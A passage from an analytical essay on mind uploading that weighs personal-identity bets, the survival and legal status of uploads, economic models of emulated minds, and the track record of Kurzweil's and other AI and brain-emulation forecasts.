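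For someone already dying, the wager instead favors uploading. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb thinks that nobody knows whether an upload would be the same person, but that a dying patient should probably accept anyway, having nothing to lose. On the table's figures, any chance above zero that the upload would be the same person is enough to justify accepting.

"Nothing to lose" is too strong, though. The payoffs assume a digital life worth living, and if the upload were the patient and were miserable, the patient would have been better off dying. The best-preserved brains will also probably come from people who choose an assisted death, who may give up weeks or months of life. Someone who gave up three months, and put each of the other five claims at 80%, would need a chance of slightly under 1% that the upload was them to break even. That is still a low threshold, but the calculation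 leaves out the burden on the family.

Anyone who values a successor needs less confidence that the upload would be them. A healthy person who counts a successor's years at 30% should prefer uploading now to never uploading if the chance that the upload would be them is above about 14%. Someone who fully agreed with Parfit would count those years at close to 100% and would hardly care about the answer to claim 5. Some people seem to feel this way. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said that they cared as much about the person they would be in 200 years, after a destructive upload, as about themselves now. The survey's commentator found this baffling and wondered whether they would really accept a 1% risk of death today as calmly as a 1% risk to the upload. People who plan to be preserved are also unusually likely to say this, and saying it requires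 no sacrifice.

A person can use the wager without settling the metaphysics, but they have to be honest about which column applies to them. Someone who wants to wake up again should not use the third column. Someone who mainly wants their projects finished, or wants a person to be there for their children, can use it, but should then ask whether a successor is the cheapest way to get that.

### Planning without an answer

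Experiments are unlikely to settle claim 5, because every theory makes the same predictions about the upload and what it would say. Gäb thinks that even the person's own point of view gives no usable test. He imagines two people whose brains are linked so that both see the same flower and have the same feelings, and argues that there would still be two experiences, one belonging to each person. He wants to know whether any future experience will be his in that sense, and no theory explains what makes an experience someone's.

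There may be no fact about whether the upload would be the same person, as Parfit would say. Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019) gives a reason not to be sure of that. Before anyone knew about genes, a philosopher could reasonably have argued that if a woman had had several partners, the only fact about which of them was the father was who took on the role. The discovery of DNA supplied another fact that many people now care about, although it didn't force anyone to define fatherhood by it. A future science of consciousness might supply such a fact about personal identity. It might equally find nothing, so no plan should assume the question will be answered by a particular date.

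While the question remains open, a person can choose arrangements that are acceptable on as many theories as possible. Staying biological for as long as life is good has no drawback on any of them, apart from the risk of missing the chance to be scanned. If a harmless scan becomes possible, storing it without running it would provide a backup in case of sudden death and would not create a second person. Once the original has died, running only one copy avoids both the branching that some psychological theories treat as fatal and the need to decide which copy to delete. On the biological view, no form of uploading preserves the person, so anyone who holds it firmly would do better to spend the money on their health.

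Charities and governments need a much less complete answer. If an upload is conscious, it can suffer, and that matters whether or not it is the person it remembers being. Questions about its property, marriage and debts are partly for society to decide. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, treat personal identity as socially constructed, which seems right for legal purposes. For example, a court could rule on whether a life insurer must pay out after a destructive scan without a theory of what a person fundamentally is.

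## How long a digital life could last, and who would control it

Suppose the first five claims are true, so that the woman is conscious in a computer and is still herself. Claim 6 is that she keeps running on terms she would accept. Whether she does depends partly on accidents and partly on the people who own the machine.

### Living longer and living forever

Let h be the chance in any one year that something destroys an upload for good. If h stays constant, uploads last 1/h years on average, and the share still running after t years is (1 − h)^t. At h = 0.1%, the average is 1,000 years, and half are destroyed within about 693 years. About 37% last 1,000 years, but only about one in 22,000 lasts 10,000 years.

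Nobody knows what h would be. The survey by McKenzie and colleagues gives a 33% chance of a preservation organisation failing during storage. Spread over a century, that is about 0.4% a year, or an average survival of 250 years. At that rate, an upload has an 80% chance of lasting 56 years, though the rate may be too low because running an upload is harder than keeping a brain cold. Giving claim 6 an 80% chance is therefore reasonable for a second lifetime but far too generous for 10,000 years.

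If the yearly chance of loss, h, stays constant at any value above zero, every upload is eventually lost. An upload can have a positive probability of surviving forever only if its yearly chances of loss fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. For example, if the chance is 0.1% in the first year and falls by 1% of its value each year, the chances sum to 10%, and about 90% of uploads are never lost.

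Now suppose the chance is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, though very slowly. About 87% of uploads survive for a million years, but all are eventually lost. Hardly anyone would care about the difference between these two futures, so a planner should focus mostly on how high h will be over the next few centuries.

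### What backups can and can't do

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate how far copying could reduce the risk. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of destruction each year, independently of the others, and engineers promptly replace any that are lost. The chance of losing all N copies in the same year is 0.01^N, which is one in a million for three copies. Any fixed number of copies will eventually all be lost, but the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time for indefinite survival to be possible. An upload that kept one copy up to year 9, two up to year 99, three up to year 999 and so on would have about a 90% chance of never losing them all, and would need only seven copies in year one million.

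This works only if the failures are independent. The table adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that destroys every copy at once.

| Copies | Average survival, independent failures only | Average survival with a 0.1% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 91 years |
| 2 | 10,000 years | 909 years |
| 3 | 1 million years | 999 years |
| 10 | 100 billion billion years | 1,000 years |

A war could destroy every data centre that holds a copy of an emulated mind. A flaw in the emulation software could corrupt all the copies together, and a bankrupt host could stop paying for any of them. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks like these to come to dominate, at which point adding copies brings no benefit. Using different hosts, countries and software would turn some shared risks into independent ones. Insurers would face a similar problem with AI systems that all run on one model,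 because a single defect could cause harm across all of them at once, as the lawyer Claudio Zucca argues in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

Backups also give thieves more to steal. If each copy has a 0.1% yearly chance of theft, someone with ten copies has a 63% chance of losing at least one within a century. Encryption would help, but the key would have to survive as well. A few well-separated copies are probably better than many. If a backup were restored, the woman would still lose whatever she had experienced since it was made, and on some theories of identity the restored upload would be someone else.

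### Depending on a host

A stored upload is not living unless someone runs it, which takes hardware, electricity, repairs and someone with the legal standing to arrange them. The processors would cost about $350 million a year at today's prices, so an endowment earning 2% above inflation would need $17.5 billion to pay for them. If the price fell to $10,000 a year, $500,000 would be enough.

Whoever controls the computer running an upload can also pause, copy, edit or delete it. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) calls a person extremely vulnerable if they need something that only one party can supply and that party is free to withhold it. Small children are close to this position but grow out of it. Airline passengers depend on a pilot for their lives, but only for a few hours and on a flight they chose. An upload with an adult's mind could remain as dependent as a small child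 for as long as it exists.

Chomanski compares making an emulation to accepting a genie's offer. The genie will let a frozen embryo grow into a child, but will put a device in the child's head that lets one other person change the child's moods and intelligence, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Accepting seems fine in a world where everyone always acts justly, and clearly wrong in a world of sadists. In the real world, whether it is right to accept depends on what would stop that person from abusing the device.

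The host's power to edit the woman makes this worse than ordinary dependence. The host could alter her until she was content with how it treated her, and then her contentment would no longer be evidence of good treatment. Even changing her speed could do harm. In Gizmodo, Sandberg asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. If a host ran her at a hundredth of normal speed to save money, she would experience less than four days while her family lived through a year.

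### Hanson's economy of copies

An upload could pay its own way by working. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do most jobs. He assumes that ems are cheap to copy, that nobody can improve them much, and that they compete in lightly regulated markets. Employers can then copy a good worker as often as they like, and wages fall. Hanson gave the formula to Gizmodo:

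wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job

Suppose the hardware costs $2 an hour and training a lawyer costs $200,000. If one lawyer works 2,000 hours, the training adds $100 an hour. If 10,000 copies of that lawyer each work 2,000 hours, it adds one cent an hour. Human lawyers could not live on the resulting wage, so they would have to rely on investments.

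Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware once a thousand people have been scanned for work. Bayesian Investor points out in a review that it matters whether wages settle 50% or 1% above subsistence. In the review's example, a worker could save a dollar an hour at 50% but only two cents at 1%.

Most of the work would go to "spurs", copies that someone creates for a short task and then deletes or retires. Hanson says ems would think of this as a part of themselves they chose not to remember, rather than as death. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that deleting an emulation with surviving copies seems at worst like property damage. That is easier to accept for a copy that has run for an hour than for one that has run for a year, because deleting the second destroys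 a year of memories that the backup lacks. Reason's review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* questions Hanson's claim that deletion would be a small loss.

Ordinary people who paid to be uploaded would probably not find work. In Hanson's model, most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people. Everyone else would have to live on savings, perhaps by running slowly, since the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed. An upload at a thousandth of human speed would cost about a thousandth as much to run, but it would experience only one year in 1,000 calendar years, while wars and bankruptcies continued at their usual rate.

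The economist Bryan Caplan criticized much of this in Econlib (2016). He argues that Hanson is wrong to predict how ems would behave from how ordinary people behave, because employers who could copy anyone would pick docile workaholics. Caplan also rejects the prediction that the economy would double about every month, which Hanson based partly on 3D printers that could copy themselves within weeks. Caplan replies that zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow real growth. Both criticisms seem right, but neither affects the prediction about wages. In another Econlib post, Caplan agrees that intelligent machines would earn only enough to subsist.

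The more serious problem is Hanson's assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI could easily pass that point before the first human emulation, which is probably decades away. In Hanson's scenario, wages stop falling at the cost of running an em because nothing cheaper can do the job. If AI could do it on a tenth of the hardware, employers would pay an em no more than about a tenth of what it needs to keep running.

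Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about human workers. Technological progress might hold wages up for a while, but in the long run scarce land and energy would probably push them below subsistence. So a person planning to upload should not count on earning a living afterwards.

### Lives worse than death

The first uploads might suffer because the technology was new. Sandberg warns in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after and might not be allowed to switch off. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, add that a volunteer might regret being uploaded at a point when ethical rules no longer allowed anyone to end the emulation. They propose a long training period before uploading, like that of astronauts,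 partly so that doubters can withdraw.

Deliberate cruelty could be much worse. Hanson expects pain to be rare because employers seldom use it on skilled workers today. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, worked hard out of fear of execution. Hanson also argues that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. This is a decent argument about owners who want money, but it doesn't apply to those who want revenge, secrets or entertainment.

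Even a small chance of such an outcome could cancel the benefit of uploading. Suppose a good digital life lasts 100 years and a captor could keep an upload suffering for 10,000. If each year of suffering is as bad as a good year is good, uploading is worth it only if the chance of capture is below about 1%. Making 1,000 stolen copies suffer for ten years each would also add up to 10,000 years of suffering. Whether the original person should fear that for herself depends on claim 5.

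People who suffer today can at least expect their suffering to end. Hanson thinks ems would usually have a right to suicide, but deleting herself would not help the woman's stolen copies, which she might not know about. So a person considering a scan should probably care more about who can get the data than about how many centuries the host promises.

### Protection and the law

Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, proposes strict privacy, encrypted or tamper-resistant hardware, and legal protection or ownership of the machine an emulation runs on, because that machine is in a sense the emulation's body. Chomanski doubts that the law alone would be enough, because the officials enforcing it would be as fallible as the hosts. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He would rather let emulations choose between competing protection agencies,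 or between countries, so that anyone who treated them badly would lose customers.

Competition between hosts would help only uploads with money, so it would help little in an economy where uploads earn no more than their running costs. A host that can pause or edit an upload can also prevent it from leaving. An upload would be in a stronger position if it owned its hardware and people it trusted held the keys.

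Ownership requires legal standing, which some US states are denying to software. On 28 April 2026, Tennessee added a law to its statutes that excludes AI, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of a "person". It passed by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors were worried about robot chief executives and chatbots standing for election, not uploads, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But an upload is a software program, so on a plain reading the woman would not be a person under Tennessee law.

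AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and bills in 12 states since 2022. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which had not become law by September 2026, would go further. It defines AI to include any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which would cover an upload. The bill would declare such systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, and any assets associated with them would belong to whoever developed, deployed or operated them. If the woman left her savings to her upload, she would in effect be leaving them to her host. The bill would also require the host to keep her under "proper oversight and control measures".

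Other proposals are moving the same way. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 to 2 in March 2026, and in September a Kentucky legislator announced a bill to confirm that AI can't be a person or be used as a shield against criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

Legislators have good reasons to stop companies from blaming their software for harm, and to keep AI systems from gaining wealth and power through legal rights. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that even if today's leading AI systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because they work in swarms. The objection about swarms hardly applies to a single upload of one woman, but it would apply to a million copies of her, who could outvote a city if each had a vote. A narrower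 law could give her property rights and protection from abuse without giving every copy a vote.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that none of the state laws or bills it examines has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. It suggests that legislators should have to renew such laws after ten years, or reconsider them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. This safeguard would have little downside, since no human upload is likely to exist within the first ten years.

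Chomanski suggests that someone who expects to survive as an upload could sign a contract with a protection agency before the scan, while they are still legally a person. A living person or an organisation would need to be able to enforce the contract. For emulated animals, Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This might suit human uploads too, because a host could edit a customer who complained. But outsiders can sue only over abuse they can detect, and a thief can copy an upload without leaving a trace.

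## How far the forecasts can be trusted

A contract signed before a brain scan helps only people who live long enough to be scanned, so anyone hoping to survive as software needs to know roughly when the technology will arrive. Kurzweil's dates are the best known. He expects AI to match people by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he has published enough dated predictions since 1990 for others to check how well his method works.

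### Kurzweil's method

Kurzweil measures how much computing a dollar buys, plots it over many decades and extends the curve. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, starts the trend at the US census of 1890, the first processed by machine, and says it continued smoothly through two world wars and the Great Depression. Each kind of hardware eventually reaches its limits, but he argues that this pushes engineers to find a replacement, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The overall curve can therefore keep rising after each technology levels off.

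Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns only to information technologies. Razors went from one blade to two and then four, but the law gives no reason to expect eight, because a razor does not process information. He thinks medicine became an information technology when biologists sequenced the human genome. In 2010 he wrote that methods for reprogramming biology would be a million times more powerful for the same cost within 20 years, which means doubling every year, since 2^20 is about 1.05 million.

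A trend in computing power does not show what people will manage to do with it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish progress that takes "grind", meaning lots of work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People predict grind fairly well but are very bad at predicting insight. Forecasters who argue from faster computers to human-level AI therefore have to show that no new ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many don't.

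Kurzweil's claim that computing has grown "doubly" exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, is also open to question. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, says that Kurzweil got this result by fitting a curve to data on silicon chips plus one much older point, which bent the curve upwards. Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve without looking at what was producing it. Luu followed the chip industry's own forecasts at the time and recalls that engineers already thought the speed-up was temporary and expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop making computers faster at the usual rate.

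### Scoring the old predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he graded his own predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct" because they would come true within a year or two, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, for a rate of 86%. Earlier that year, according to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), he had counted only 108 predictions and claimed 102 successes, or 94%. The total depends on how the judge divides sentences into separate predictions, so percentages from different judges are only roughly comparable.

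Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Sandberg on backups for uploads, organised an independent audit called *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, who marked each from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The rules were:

- A statement counted if it had come true in the United States by 2011, two years late.
- Judges had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by words like "routinely", and whether that reader could have profited from the prediction.
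- Ambiguous statements got no benefit of the doubt.
- Obvious predictions counted in full.

These rules are strict about wording but lenient about dates and difficulty. The volunteers marked 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, who could choose which statements to judge, gave harsher ratings.

In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made more than 3,000 judgements on 105 statements about 2019. They agreed unanimously on only five, all of which they marked false. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the full breakdown and lists some of the failures, including a virtual touch environment that was supposed to be "widely available and fully convincing". Luu checked the predictions in a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence for his accuracy.

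| Judge | Predictions | Right or nearly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil*, main group | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil*, second group | The same | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given | Not given |

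Much of the gap between Kurzweil's ratings of his forecasts and other people's comes from how he interprets his own wording. He rated "essentially correct" his prediction that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, but his first example was a drone with a wingspan of four and a half feet. He gave the same rating to his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers "on and around their bodies", and counted the printer on a person's desk to get close to a dozen.

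The audits have problems too. The volunteers came mostly from online communities interested in the future, and some may not have known how widespread a new device was. Kurzweil's predictions also depend on one another, so one mistake about virtual reality could make several of them fail. Even so, the volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to want a particular result. Their figures suggest that he is right somewhat less than half the time over ten years and about a quarter of the time over twenty.

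Many of Kurzweil's predictions were specific, and Armstrong thinks that even 30% accuracy is much better than chance. But it's far too low to use a typical Kurzweil date as a planning assumption.

### Computing against medicine

In a comment on Armstrong's audit, one reader who had also graded the predictions said that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. His predictions about speech recognition and translation apps had come true, though only in the few years before the comment. Carbon nanotube chips, which he had expected by 2019, were still not close to arriving in 2020.

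Kurzweil's errors in computing are also easier to forgive, because in a fast-growing field a large error may amount to a short delay. He predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In 2010 the fastest machine in the world reached about an eighth of that speed, but IBM was already building one that would reach the target in 2012, so his prediction was only about three years early.

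Kurzweil's forecasts have been much less accurate in medicine. He predicted that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019, and *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) gives the US figure as 78.9. The error is only about a fifth, but US life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year when he wrote about it in 2001, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 105 years.

People who hope to live until uploading is possible are relying on another of Kurzweil's predictions, "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than one year to a person's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu found that in 2001 Kurzweil expected to reach it within ten years, and that by 2016 he expected it by 2029, so the predicted date had slipped 18 years in 15 years. Sarosiek (2025) reports in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* that Kurzweil says in his 2024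 book that "diligent people" will get there by around 2030. The date has barely moved since 2016, and the prediction can soon be checked.

Kurzweil based the 2001 prediction on a claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. Luu puts the real figure at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which offers little evidence about how to extend the longest lives.

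His marking of the cancer predictions shows a similar problem. He marked as correct his prediction that bioengineered treatments would reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease, because US cancer deaths fell from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007. But he gave better imaging as a major reason for the fall, and said the effect of the new genetic drugs would show up only in later statistics. He therefore had no evidence yet that bioengineered treatments had reduced deaths.

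The nanotechnology forecasts in Kurzweil's 2024 book have even less support. He expects tiny robots to repair the body from inside, but Sarosiek objects that this requires understanding how they would affect the whole body, which researchers don't. A planner should therefore discount Kurzweil's dates for the medicine that is supposed to keep people alive until 2045 much more heavily than his dates for AI.

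### The 2029 date in late 2026

Kurzweil has long held to his forecast of 2029. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet, under rules they negotiated, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by then. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Kurzweil has said that if a computer passes in 2033, he'll lose the bet but his vision will still have been "essentially correct".

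That seems fair for this prediction. His critics mostly expected such a machine to take far longer or never to arrive, and four years is a small error in a forecast made decades earlier. It's less fair for someone deciding whether to pay for brain preservation, because they could die in those four years.

Kurzweil's date no longer looks extreme. By late 2026 AI could complete many tasks that would take a skilled person hours, and it was doing a growing share of AI companies' own research. It is also reaching the milestones people use to measure how far it has to go. In a discussion of *2025 in AI predictions*, one reader thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably already write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description. Sarosiek cites a 2023 paper about GPT-4 to argue that language models lack common-sense reasoning, an objection that has held up less well than Kurzweil's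 date.

Other forecasts have also moved towards Kurzweil's. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that leaders of some AI companies expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends put it in the 2030s. The largest recent survey of AI researchers dates from 2023 and is already badly out of date. Its median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before.

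Those researchers gave very different dates for questions that sound alike. They put the full automation of all jobs at 2116, 69 years after their date for machines that are better than people at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of this gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but they also report that rewording a question can move the median by 10 to 15 years. They give the shift towards earlier dates more weight because several different methods agree on it. The agreement is some evidence, but the forecasters were all watching the same AI systems improve and could all be overreacting.

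A planner should now take 2029 seriously as one possible date for human-level AI. Kurzweil deserves credit for that, but it does little to support his other dates. He expected researchers to reach it by reverse-engineering the human brain, whereas AI companies got most of the way by training large networks on text and other data, without knowing how the brain works. Human-level AI could therefore arrive in 2029, as he predicted, without the knowledge of the brain that uploading requires.

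### Promises about brains

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005, told a TED audience in 2009 that scientists could build a model of a human brain within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex, and a human brain has almost three million times as many.

Markram also helped start the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott it in 2014, partly because they thought a simulation of the whole brain was premature. When the project ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases and shared computing tools that researchers use, but no simulated human brain. Nobody had the measurements such a model would need, so money was not the only obstacle.

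The "uploaded" fly had a precedent in 2014, when enthusiasts connected a simple program based on the worm's wiring to a Lego robot, which backed away when it bumped into things. Some news stories described this as a worm's mind in a robot body. As with the fly, people had chosen how the simulated neurons connected to the body, so what the robot did was very weak evidence that the program had captured the worm's behaviour.

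In 2014 Sandberg tried to make forecasts of emulation more systematic by publishing a Monte Carlo model. It repeatedly draws random values for unknowns, such as how much computing an emulation needs and how fast hardware improves, and counts how often emulation arrives by each year. The middle of the resulting range is around 2060. The estimate of a 50% chance by 2064 that some people credit to the 2008 roadmap probably comes from this model, since the roadmap mainly estimated what emulation would require at each level of detail.

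A model like this is useful because anyone can change an assumption and see how the forecast date changes. But its probabilities are only as reliable as the guesses that go into it. Armstrong and Sotala thought the case for brain emulation was one of the few to show convincingly that a predicted technology could be reached through a lot of hard work, without new insights. That now looks too optimistic, because nobody knows how many experiments it will take to learn the rules by which synapses change.

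Forecasts for a human emulation differ by nearly 80 years. Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s, Sandberg's model gives about 2060, and the median estimate from neuroscientists in the survey on memory was about 2125.

### When experts expect digital minds

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about "digital minds", meaning computers that have subjective experience. The median answer was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The table gives the median chance that somebody will have created one by each date. The last column divides the increase by the number of years, which is only a rough guide because the medians come from separate answers.

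| By the end of | Median probability | Points added per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% | |
| 2030 | 20% | 3.1 |
| 2040 | 40% | 2 |
| 2050 | 50% | 1 |
| 2100 | 65% | 0.3 |

The probability rises fastest in the next few years and hardly at all after 2050. For brain emulation, the pattern would be nearly the opposite, with very little chance before 2040 and more later. The participants were mostly forecasting conscious AI. They thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital mind to be an AI built by machine learning.

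So the 50% by 2050 is not an estimate of the chance of being uploaded by then. The survey is more informative about claim 4, whether an emulation could be conscious, but only on whether this is possible in principle.

The sample probably leans towards believers in digital minds. Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups on digital minds, AI policy organisations and personal contacts. Of the 67 participants, 18 studied digital minds and only two worked in industry. Caviola and Saad warn about this and point to a larger, more representative survey of AI researchers, in which the median researcher also gave conscious AI a 50% chance of existing by 2050. The US public gave the same year. This makes it less likely that the date comes only from the choice of participants, but neither AI researchers nor the public are experts on consciousness.

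### Whether the dates are wishful thinking

Critics have long suspected that people predict a singularity because they hope it will save them from death. *Waiting for the Rapture*, an editorial in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special issue on the singularity, complained that believers predict fabulous advances within a period "so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". Kevin Kelly of *Wired* had already formulated this suspicion as the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date they could still expect to be alive.

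Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, compared with the roughly 18% expected by chance if the dates had been scattered evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compared forecasters' ages with the number of years they expected AI to take. If the law were true, older forecasters should expect AI much sooner than younger ones, but the correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

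The data do show a different bias. Armstrong and Sotala found that people tended to predict that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong soon. They also reported that experts did no better than amateurs, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. They took it to record whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how that person had reached the prediction.

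When Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly, 54% of those trying to build general AI predicted it within 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside AI and futurism. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense because anyone who thinks general AI is centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on it. Asking the people who work on a technology when it will arrive therefore tends to produce early dates, even if they all answer honestly.

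These tests cover AI, but the law might still fit forecasts about life extension, which bear much more directly on the forecaster's hope of surviving. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, so he is unlikely to see his singularity unless medicine first extends his life. He expects longevity escape velocity in 2030, when he'll be 82. He most needs this prediction to be right, and his record is worst in this field. One person's dates can't confirm a general law, and he may simply have used the same method for all his forecasts, but planners should be most suspicious of forecasts about life extension.

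Other critics think the vision resembles religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compares popular books about AI, including Kurzweil's, with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, a corrupt world soon gives way to a perfect one, where people have new and better bodies. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray treats the hope of uploading as part of a longer history of attempts to use science to escape death, which includes Victorian séances. Sarosiek calls Kurzweil's view a "secular eschatology", a doctrine of the last days without God.

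Belief in the singularity and digital immortality resembles religious belief, which may explain its appeal, but the resemblance isn't evidence about whether the technology is possible. People told myths about human flight for thousands of years before engineers built aeroplanes. It is more useful to compare how believers respond when a prediction fails. Some religious groups recalculate the date and carry on, and Luu found that Kurzweil kept using the same method after most of his testable predictions had failed.

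Political critics focus more on who benefits. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that the race to build AGI grew out of transhumanism and related movements, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They say the promise of utopia distracts from the harm AI companies are doing now, especially to disadvantaged people. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that Silicon Valley's visions of superintelligence and eternal life are scientifically implausible and give billionaires an excuse to ignore present problems and gather more power.

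It makes sense to ask who is funding a forecast and what they want in return, because a company that needs billions of dollars from investors benefits if those investors believe that AGI is close. But a self-serving forecast can still be true. Measurements of AI's progress don't depend on the founders' motives, and a technology that concentrates power in a few companies would be more worrying if it worked.

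Defenders of the vision are right that a forecaster's motives can't refute a forecast, but motives can make it weaker evidence. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that medicine will reach longevity escape velocity by 2035. A neutral expert might predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 30% of the time if it were not, so hearing that prediction should raise the planner's estimate to about 43%. Someone desperate for it to be true might predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it were not, so their prediction should raise the estimate only to about 22%.

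Kurzweil's hopes are a good reason to discount his judgement when he chooses which number to extrapolate, decides what "essentially correct" means, or says that the medicine will arrive just in time. Evidence that other people can check, such as published computing prices and independent tests of AI, does not need the same discount.

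## How a plan should weigh an unlikely but very large outcome

Discounting Kurzweil's forecasts makes digital immortality less likely, but not impossible. Some people argue that even a remote chance of it should shape a plan, because an endless life would be worth so much. Assessing that argument requires a rough estimate of the probability and a rule for acting on it.

### Multiplying the six claims

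Modest disagreements about each of the six claims lead to huge disagreements about how likely digital immortality is. If each claim has an 80% chance, digital immortality is about 26% likely. At 50% each, the chance falls to 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, and at 20% each, to about one in 16,000.

The answer also depends on how many steps someone lists. A sceptic could split claim 2, that someone builds a copying technique, into recording brains, scanning them, tracing the neurons, learning how synapses change and running the model. Giving each of these five steps a probability of 80% would lower the claim's probability from 80% to 33% without any new evidence about brains. Each step would need a probability of about 96% to keep the claim at 80%. A sensible check is to estimate the probability of the whole claim first and compare it with the product of the steps.

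Multiplying the separate probabilities of claims that tend to be true or false together causes the opposite error, making the combination look too unlikely. Suppose a planner considers two pictures of the world equally likely. In the first, transhumanists are broadly right and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true. In the second, they are broadly wrong and each has a 10% chance. Each claim then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all six are true is about 27%, not 1.6%. Conditional estimates would capture this. Learning that the first claim was true would make the first picture more likely, so the second claim should get 82%, and the third 89% if the first two were true.

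That example is exaggerated, because a breakthrough in AI would provide little evidence about whether a copy is the same person. If only the three technical claims move together in this way, and the other three stay at 50%, the probability that all six are true is about 4.6%.

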